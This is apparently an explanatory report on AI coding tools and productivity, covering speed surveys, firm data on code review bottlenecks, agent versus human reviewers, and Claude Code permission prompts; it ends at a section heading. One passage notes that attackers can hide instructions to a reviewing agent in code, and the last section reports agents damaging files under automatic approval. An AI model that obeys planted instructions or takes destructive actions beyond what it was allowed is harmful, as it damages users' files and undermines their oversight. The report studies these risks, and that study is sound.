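Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, to separate AI's effect on the value of their work from its effect on their speed. The median respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast, but the median increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. When the same wording was used for each date, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The gap between speed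 and value fits the theory of task substitution.

The survey is weaker evidence about the size of the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The March 2025 figure also covers a period when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results could differ because the survey covered different people doing different work, or because respondents remembered AI as more useful than it was.

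### Comparing two AI models on a fixed task

By November 2026, METR had tried the fixed-task design in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

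This design avoids the main problems of the second trial, because nobody could hold back a task that suited AI or had to work without it. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one, so it cannot show how either compares with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 had made people 19% slower on this task than working by hand, the same result would mean that Fable 5 saved them about a third of their time. If Opus 4.6 had halved the time, Fable 5 would have saved more than 70%.

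The choice of task also matters. Participants could quickly measure whether a change had made the program faster, so a better model might save much less time on work that takes longer to check.

A much larger study of everyday work, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), found no clear benefit from newer models. It used an unplanned interruption in June 2026, when a US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua compared the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

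The share of pull requests merged is a poor measure of time saved, however. It was already above 90% before the release of Fable 5, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them had merged 95%. A merged change also counts the same under this measure even if it took half as long to finish.

Hua's count of merged pull requests is more informative. Across six other model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. That is hard to reconcile with a speedup of around 1.8 times in everyday work. The two studies do not directly conflict, because Hua looked only at the first week after each upgrade, and the pilot compared models further apart than those in most single upgrades. Developers who save time may also take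 on larger changes or do something other than write code. Still, the pilot's result may not carry over to a developer's whole week.

### Whether the 2025 slowdown still holds

The 19% slowdown measured in early 2025 probably no longer applied to experienced open-source developers by the end of that year. Both intervals in the second trial have an upper limit of a 9% slowdown, and most of the known biases would have hidden time savings. A small slowdown remains possible on the kinds of task that developers submitted. The first trial's interval began at a 2% slowdown, so the two sets of results overlap.

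Developers' reluctance to give up AI is weaker evidence of a speedup than it may seem, because most participants in the first trial also kept using their AI editor after it had slowed them down. The transcripts, the merged code and the survey all suggest a gain, but they rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, and both people and language models tend to make these estimates too high. These sources make it more likely that AI was saving time by early 2026, but they don't show whether the typical saving was 10% or 50%.

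The evidence for the models of late 2026 is even more indirect, because none of these studies randomly assigned people to do the same work either with those models or by hand. If developers were already saving time with the agents of late 2025, better models have probably increased the saving on tasks like the one in METR's pilot.

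## Code review as a bottleneck in 718 firms

METR timed individual developers and did not count the time their code spent waiting for review. A firm gains from faster coding only if somebody also reviews the extra code and puts it into use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), examines whether this happens. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms. Those that adopted coding agents wrote 30% more lines of code but did not finish significantly more work. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. A November 2026 update puts the increase in finished work at about 14%, still far less than the increase in code.

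### What changed after firms adopted agents

The data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity. The August version covers about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. Jellyfish combines staff records, code repositories, calendars and logs of AI use with data from issue trackers such as Jira, where teams list their tasks. An issue is a single task, such as fixing a bug, and an epic is an entire project or feature. Teams resolve an issue once its code is running in the live product, so Chen and Stratton measure output by resolved issues and epics.

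Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects, raising lines of code by 12%, commits (saved changes to the code) by 9% and pull requests by 5%. Only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all significant.

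Neither kind of tool significantly raised the number of resolved issues or epics. The estimates were slightly above zero, and for agents they rule out an increase of more than 12%. They don't rule out smaller gains, and many firms would welcome a 10% increase in finished work.

The abstract of the August version gives the direction of the effects on review but not their size. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article, puts the increase in review time at 49%. The figures for the November version come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a newsletter article about the update.

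| After adopting agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November estimate of the increase in resolved issues is higher than the largest increase compatible with the August version's data. Firms may have been getting more out of agents by the summer of 2026, when they had better models and more practice. But the set of firms also changed, and the estimate is uncertain enough that some of the difference could be chance. Either way, the August finding of no significant gain doesn't describe the latest data.

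### How review can cancel out faster coding

Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week and review 10, and agents raise the number it writes to 13. If the reviewers can still review only 10, the team still ships 10, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by three a week. If each change also takes 25% longer to review, the reviewers finish only eight a week, and the team ships less than it did without agents.

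In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both how much code developers produce and how good that code is when it reaches a reviewer. More code means more reviews, and worse code makes each review take more work. A firm can handle more reviews by moving people from writing to reviewing, but according to the model, it needs better AI to reduce the extra work caused by worse code.

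To see how far moving people would help, suppose the team has 400 working hours a week and anyone can write or review. Before agents, a change takes 30 hours to write and 10 to review. Agents cut the writing time to 23 hours, making the team about 30% faster at writing.

| | Hours to write a change | Hours to review it | Changes shipped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 30 | 10 | 10 |
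| With agents, reviews unchanged | 23 | 10 | 12.1 |
| With agents, reviews 50% longer | 23 | 15 | 10.5 |
| With agents, reviews 70% longer | 23 | 17 | 10 |

Even if reviews take no longer than before, the team ships only 21% more, because agents speed up only part of the work. If each change takes seven more hours to review, the team loses that entire gain. The break-even rule applies here too, but the developer who saves the time and the reviewer who loses it may be different people. In that case, the developer can truthfully report working faster even though the team gains nothing.

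Firms did move people towards review. Woodruff reports that, in the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. But people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, so a firm cannot add much review capacity by hiring people who have never seen its code. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that a single senior colleague had to approve all changes on their project and got to the junior's work about once a week.

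### More code or worse code

Pipeline Mag argues that the main problem is code quality. The average pull request did not get significantly longer, but the share in which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%. It concludes that adding reviewers may address the wrong cause.

Judging by the same figures, the number of pull requests seems to matter at least as much as their quality. If every request for changes leads to one more round of review, the average pull request used to take 1.13 rounds and now takes 1.25, an increase of 11%. There are also 23% more pull requests, so the total number of rounds rises by about 36%, mostly because of the added pull requests. Each round may also take more effort, since comments per pull request rose by 35%, and quality would then account for more of the extra work. Firms absorbed part of that work by raising the share of workers who review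 code by 14%.

The longer review time includes waiting, so it does not measure how much more effort reviewers put in. When reviewers are already busy, a little more work can cause a lot more waiting. In a standard queueing model, if a reviewer can handle μ changes a week and λ arrive at random times, the average change takes 1/(μ − λ) weeks from submission to approval. If the reviewer can handle 10 changes a week and receives 7, the average change takes a third of a week. If 8 arrive, it takes half a week, so 14% more work makes reviews take 50% longer.

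The November version separates waiting time from review time. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. A longer queue explains the wait but not necessarily the longer reviews. Reviewers may have found more to correct, or busy reviewers and authors may have taken longer to answer each other.

Longer waits for review alone also can't explain why so little of the extra code became finished work. If review takes three days instead of two, each change arrives a day later, but the team still finishes as many changes per week once the queue stops growing. Lasting losses must have other causes, such as people spending hours reviewing and revising instead of doing new work, or pull requests that nobody merges.

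Evidence from open-source projects supports the idea that agents lower the quality of code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) estimates that agents led to 28% to 38% more commits but made the code more complex. In projects that had not used AI code editors before agents, a score of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% if the team had not saved instructions for its AI tools in the project, and by 27% if it had. If the instructions caused the difference, firms could improve the code that reaches reviewers by writing them, without waiting for better models. But more disciplined teams may be more likely to write instructions, and the paper presents the finding as a hypothesis.

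Users of the software may not notice worse code if reviewers catch the problems. Chen and Stratton's November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff takes this as a sign that review is working, but points out that serious outages may not show up in a count of bug reports.

### How well the comparison holds up

The design assumes that adopters and other firms would have changed in the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that firms need time to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a pilot before they buy a tool. The time this takes varies greatly between firms, for reasons that may have little to do with how fast they are growing. This argument is more convincing for firms that started looking at the same time than for firms that adopted because they were expanding or had fallen behind.

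*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of hiring and employment, compares firms whose contract reviews with GitHub came earlier with firms whose reviews came later, since the review date affects when a firm adopts Copilot. This comparison is easier to defend than one based on when firms chose to adopt, because a contract date is less likely to depend on how a firm's engineering teams are doing.

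Differences in growth between adopters and other firms would not easily explain the gap between code and finished work, because growth should affect both in the same direction. A more serious problem is that some firms may have tightened their review rules around the time they adopted agents. The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. If many firms did this, some of the longer review time reflects stricter rules instead of worse code. That time may still be a cost to the firm of using agents, but managers could reduce it by changing the rules. The engineer's account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are.

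Chen and Stratton suggest that their increases in code are at the lower end of what other researchers have found because many workers at an adopting firm may not use agents. The effect on the whole firm would then be smaller than the effect on each user. This would apply to both lines of code and resolved issues, so it does not explain the difference between them.

Counting issues may also understate the gain in output, because teams might put more into each issue once coding takes less effort. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no sign that the average had changed. This method can detect teams taking on bigger tasks, but probably not teams doing the same tasks more thoroughly, with better tests or documentation, because the tasks would look the same.

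Some of the extra code may not belong to any issue. A developer who builds a small personal tool with an agent adds lines of code and perhaps a pull request, but may never record the tool in the team's tracker. This resembles the task substitution that Cunningham and Whitfill describe. The issue count would then still be correct for planned work but would undercount what people made overall.

The number of issues also depends on how fast a firm decides what to build. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, lists product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes among the steps that delayed software before AI, and agents that write code do little to speed up these steps. If managers plan 100 issues a month, developers cannot resolve many more than 100 for long, even if code review is fast. The longer reviews show that review became a tighter constraint after adoption, but other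 steps may also have limited the number of issues resolved.

Jellyfish's customers may also be unusual. Firms that pay for detailed records of their engineering work may review code more strictly than others, so agents might save less time there than at a start-up where developers merge their own code.

### Effects on employment

Firms could also benefit from agents by employing fewer people instead of producing more. Chen and Stratton found no sign of this up to March 2026. They measured total employment by the number of people who listed the firm as their employer on LinkedIn, and their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. They counted engineers by activity in Jellyfish's records. Those estimates are less precise and rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a 10% fall in the number of engineers could have gone undetected.

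Headcount can take time to change, because firms often reduce hiring before they dismiss anyone. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's models described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviews cover more than software development, and the companies are not a random sample, but the interviews suggest that a stable headcount in the first year or so may not last.

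### Why studies of pull requests find larger gains

Microsoft's engineers appear to have gained more from agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of them from January to April 2026, as Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI spread through the company. Developers operate both agents by typing in a text window. Engineers who adopted either one merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted through the four months. They already had access to Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding these agents to older tools.

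This 24% is almost the same as the 23% increase in pull requests in Chen and Stratton's August version, although Murphy-Hill and colleagues count merged pull requests by individual adopters, while Chen and Stratton count all pull requests at a firm. Chen and Stratton also count finished issues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues do not, but they caution that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

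If pull requests rose by 23% and resolved issues by no more than 12%, each resolved issue took at least 10% more pull requests on average than before. In the November version, the increase in pull requests per issue is about 19%. Developers may be dividing the same work into more pieces, or using some pull requests to repair earlier ones. The average pull request stayed the same length, but it could still contain less work, because Kwa's analysis suggests that AI makes code longer.

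Studies of individuals can also miss a bottleneck that the whole team shares. Suppose ten developers each submit one change a week, and the team can review ten a week. Five of them adopt agents and submit 1.3 changes each, so 11.5 arrive every week. If reviewers pick changes at random, the adopters will get about 5.7 merged and the others about 4.3. The adopters seem 30% more productive than their colleagues, but the team still ships ten changes. There is no evidence that this happened at Microsoft, but comparing adopters with their colleagues would not reveal it if it had.

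The measured effect of an agent also depends on who adopts it. At Microsoft, engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than engineers who had created none. The odds more than tripled when over a quarter of an engineer's colleagues under the same senior manager were already using it. Researchers therefore have to separate the agent's effect from the habits of the people and teams who choose it. Platform Engineering (2026) reports a Jellyfish analysis in which teams with high AI adoption completed about twice as many pull requests. Chen and Stratton found a much smaller increase in data from the same company, partly because they compared changes over time instead of comparing keen adopters with everyone else.

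Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same shrinkage among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched users of AI tools with similar developers and estimated that code completion and two generations of agents together increased commits by 180%. But projects increased by only 50%, and releases, the versions developers publish for others to use, by 30%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, they also found that AI led to more releases in popular app stores without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

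These results independently support Chen and Stratton's main finding, because they come from different data and a different measure of output. They also make it less likely that new approval rules at a few companies explain the finding. But 30% more releases is a substantial gain, and developers on GitHub can often publish without anyone's approval, so review is probably not the only reason that code grows faster than finished software.

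### Whether the bottleneck will last

Automated review could relieve the people who now do most of the checking. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had used AI review tools, but these tools had appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests and written 23.3% of review comments. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that reviews by Copilot increased tenfold in under a year and that an agent now takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform. But an automated review saves a person's time only if that person can rely on it. A senior engineer who still reads every line afterwards has the tool's comments to read as well.

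Better models could help by producing code that needs fewer corrections, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* predicts that AI will ease the human bottlenecks as it improves. So far, review has not kept up. Between the paper's August and November versions, the estimated effect of agents on finished work rose, but so did their effect on review time. According to O'Reilly, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed the team down anymore, and that verification, review and security were now the bottlenecks. That team has early access to strong models, so better AI alone does not seem to be enough to remove the constraint.

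Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. In Woodruff's account, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. These projections rest on assumptions with little more than a year or two of experience with agents behind them. They still show that output could grow considerably even if the bottleneck lasts, and that most of the possible gain depends on how fast firms can check code. Firms can also shorten the queue by reviewing less, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) documents at one company.

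## How one company doubled its output and thinned its reviews

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, but the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with a written comment from a person had fallen from about 39% to about 21%.

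*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses an unnamed company's code history and logs of AI use, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories. The researchers regard it as close to a best case for AI. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

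### How much of the doubling came from AI

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output even more, so staff turnover does not explain the increase. But the raw figure includes the effects of everything that changed at the company during those months.

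To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design based on when each developer started using Cursor or Claude Code. They estimated an immediate jump in output when a developer starts using AI and a further gain that grows with the amount of AI-written code the developer has produced. In their preferred model, which controls for anything that affected all developers in a given month, the jump is about 12%. At April 2026 levels of use, the two effects together bring output to 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

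The remaining increase, a factor of about 1.4, was shared by developers regardless of their recorded AI use. Some of it may still be due to AI, because 36 of the 113 developers the researchers counted as never using AI had opened at least one pull request with the AI label.

| Estimate | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change, early 2025 to April 2026 | 109% |
| Preferred model, at April 2026 levels of use | 46% |
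| Average effect after adoption, removing month-by-month changes | 22% |
| Average effect, Borusyak method | 14% (borderline) |
| Average effect, Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 18% (not significant) |

The last two methods are stricter because they compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted. Simpler methods also compare them with earlier adopters, whose output AI may still be changing. The researchers argue that the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the date rather than to AI use. The two strict estimates are also more comparable to the 22% than to the 46% because, like the 22%, they average in the early months, when people had little practice. Even so, neither strict estimate clearly excludes zero.

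The 46% may also include gains that AI didn't cause, because developers who produce more for any reason, such as a lighter meeting schedule, also accumulate more AI-written code. The evidence that AI raised output at this company is fairly strong, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But longer pull requests don't prove that people got more done, because AI tends to write more lines for the same purpose, and the number of files per pull request barely changed. Chen and Stratton checked whether extra code became finished work at 718 firms, but the researchers here could not, because they had no issue-tracker data.

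### Where the extra pull requests went

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level because the company had more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The shares of pull requests that people reviewed make the change look like a cut in careful review. The picture is different in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had about 310 afterwards:

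| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review, with or without a human one | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on an estimated two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number merged without a human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals (those with no written comment) roughly doubled. This suggests that each person had a fairly fixed amount of time or patience for detailed review, and that the extra pull requests mostly received quick approvals or none.

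A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have studied it closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it. Reviewers may also have had less to say because an automated reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems. The fall in comments therefore probably overstates the fall in scrutiny, but the rise in pull requests with no human review is not ambiguous in this way.

Reviewing an individual AI-written change did not get faster. Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Among merged pull requests that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in early 2026. Overall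 delays fell in 2026 mainly because more pull requests skipped this kind of review, some of them through a new system of AI review and automatic approval.

The company reduced its average checking time under the break-even rule by checking less rather than more efficiently. The rule does not account for missed errors.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The researchers found no clear sign that developers had to undo or repair more of their changes, as they should have if thinner review had let many more bugs through. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the week after merging AI-labeled work, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in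 general, not especially with repairs.

Judging by these measures, a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, but they would not capture several other kinds of damage. If the share of pull requests that are reverted stays the same while the number of pull requests triples, the number of reverts also about triples. Users notice how many faults reach them, whatever percentage of changes those faults represent.

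The test for follow-up fixes compares AI-labeled pull requests with others, but it would be more relevant to compare carefully reviewed code with code that wasn't. If thinner review let more bugs through in human and AI-written code alike, this test would show no difference. It also counts only fixes by the original developer within 14 days, so it misses bugs that a colleague repairs or that a customer finds a month later.

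At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The company's data don't show whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs, which would be good news, or repairing new AI-written code, which would be bad news.

The researchers also had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code had become to maintain. These problems can take a long time to appear, and much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the records ended. The share of pull requests with the AI label rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

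### Whether the old reviews were necessary

Before the surge, half of the company's pull requests already received only approvals without comments. If those reviews rarely changed anything, dropping some of them saved time and did little harm.

Evidence from Meta supports this for carefully chosen changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. It checks where a change came from, estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and has an AI reviewer read the code. Anything that fails a check goes to a person. RADAR considers the half of changes from trusted automated sources with the lowest estimated risk, but by default only the safest 5% of changes written by people. It has merged more than 331,000 changes. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a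 third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, so these ratios do not show that it reviews code better than people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would have about one thirteenth the incident rate of the riskiest 10%, whoever reviewed them. A stronger test would send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Still, the low number of incidents among more than 300,000 merged changes is good evidence that a company can identify a large amount of code that does not need human review. It does not show that the unreviewed pull requests at the other company were equally safe.

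Reviewers' own accounts suggest that some of the lost scrutiny was scrutiny they would have preferred to keep. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analyzed survey responses from 2,590 others, collected in July and August 2026. They asked some of those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted programming how often certain problems now occurred:

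| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

About 9% of the people invited took part in the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But respondents had little reason to exaggerate how superficial their own reviews were. Reviewers may also be leaving fewer comments because they are using their time better and no longer comment on details such as variable names. In the survey, 71% said they now concentrated more on high-level matters such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed.

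Familiarity with agents may also make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell over this period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved and reviewers were right to trust it more.

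Human review of agent-written code became more common in a sample of public GitHub projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. This is compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who studied how reviewers behaved rather than whether anyone reviewed the code. The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40% of the agent pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Managers at the company with the doubling target had also given people a reason to merge quickly, which many open-source maintainers do not have.

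The main part of Agarwal and colleagues' work is a theory of how AI changes code review, built from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. Many of the programmers who wrote them worry about a vicious circle in which overloaded reviewers skim, so they learn less about the code and find the next review harder. This is opinion rather than measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. People would take longer to check an agent's work, and longer to do the work by hand after an agent failed, but these delays would not appear in counts of reverts or fixes.

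The survey by Newman and colleagues only partly supports this worry. Some 62% of respondents said reviewing felt less like mentoring than it used to, but they were split on whether it had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. People cannot keep up with agents, and agents' mistakes tend to look plausible, so reviewers approve code because it reads well and passes its tests. Their reviews slow everyone down without providing real assurance. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review. Agents can review every change at once, run the tests and write explanations for the rest of the team. People would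 still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

The company's records fit this description of human review under pressure. Rushed reviewers approve bad code, but that does not show that agents catch what careful reviewers would. Monperrus presents no new experiment on this and relies partly on agents' success at fixing bugs, which is a different task from noticing them in someone else's work.

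*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim more directly on 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half had escaped review and been reported later. Agents then reviewed the original code without being told that it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most important comments 71.9% of the time.

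| Reviewer | Bugs caught in the original review | Bugs that escaped it | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Best agent | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The agent found almost two thirds of the bugs that had escaped human review and missed a fifth of those that people had caught. For this mix of bugs, removing the human reviewers would lower the detection rate from 82% to 72%. Yang and colleagues' choice of bugs determined the human figures, so the table does not show that agents are better reviewers than people.

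Whether those ten percentage points justify a person's time depends on how much harm a missed bug would do. Suppose one pull request in 20 contains a bug, and a human review takes 20 minutes. A person reviewing alongside the agent would catch one extra bug in roughly every 200 reviews, which would take about 67 hours. That is a poor use of time for an internal dashboard but could be worthwhile for software that handles payments. The calculation leaves out other benefits of human review. Yang and colleagues found that people were much better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

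The agent would probably have done worse at the company with the doubling target. Agents performed up to 25.5% worse on two large private repositories, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The company's records also end in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, caught only 47.7% of the bugs in the open-source test. Within about five months, Opus 5 caught 71.9%, so a policy that was reckless in early 2026 may be reasonable for some code by the end of the year.

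Monperrus recognizes that an agent may overlook the same kinds of mistake it makes when writing code, and proposes specialized security reviewers. For missed bugs in general, Monperrus suggests having several independent agents review each change. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, combining several reviews helped only a little, and three reviews by different models worked no better than three by the same model. Agents also tended to accept what they read as true. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. An agent that writes a faulty change with a convincing description could mislead a reviewing agent in the same way. Monperrus adds that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that no complete defense against this exists.

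Monperrus and Yang and colleagues would all keep people in charge of consequential changes and let agents handle some routine ones, but they disagree about which changes are routine. Monperrus includes ordinary features, bug fixes and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), which make up most of what developers produce. Yang and colleagues would leave only narrow changes with minor consequences to agents alone. They found that agents were worse at spotting bugs in large changes and in bug fixes. Meta's default of 5% for human-written changes is closer to their position. For most features and bug fixes, the evidence so far favors keeping the human reviewer and adding an agent.

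An additional reviewer may not save people any time, however. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, most respondents said AI had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than others did, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI.

Among respondents who picked the two most helpful changes to how their teams worked, the most common choice was a requirement that authors review their own pull requests before asking a colleague to. This returns some of the checking to the person who saved time by using the agent, though it may not reduce the total time spent on checking. Developers who have to read the agent's code before submitting it will also judge more accurately whether delegating the task was worthwhile.

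## How closely people check an agent's actions

An agent can do damage before anyone reviews its code, for example by deleting files or sending private data to the wrong place. Many agents therefore ask their user for permission before they act. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous request each, only 13.6% refused it.

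### What a permission prompt costs

In a permission prompt, an agent asks its user to approve an action before taking it. Claude Code in its Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this can add up to dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

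In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of 34 people from outside the software industry made decisions about 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action. At that pace, answering 30 prompts takes four minutes. For an hour-long task that already needs 20 minutes of supervision, those four minutes raise the break-even reliability from about 33% to 40%.

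An agent that asks for permission also stops until the user answers. Someone who leaves for lunch may come back to find that it asked after one minute and did nothing for the next hour. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for people than working. Permission prompts are only one cause of this waiting. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026), which Hochstein discusses, estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

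*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about permission prompts. One interviewee felt that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster.

Users can avoid the prompts by approving whole types of command in advance or turning them off. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, but this takes effort to set up. By Anthropic's count in mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

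Turning approval prompts off has led to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, a prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. These counts don't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody reports sessions where nothing went wrong.

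### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

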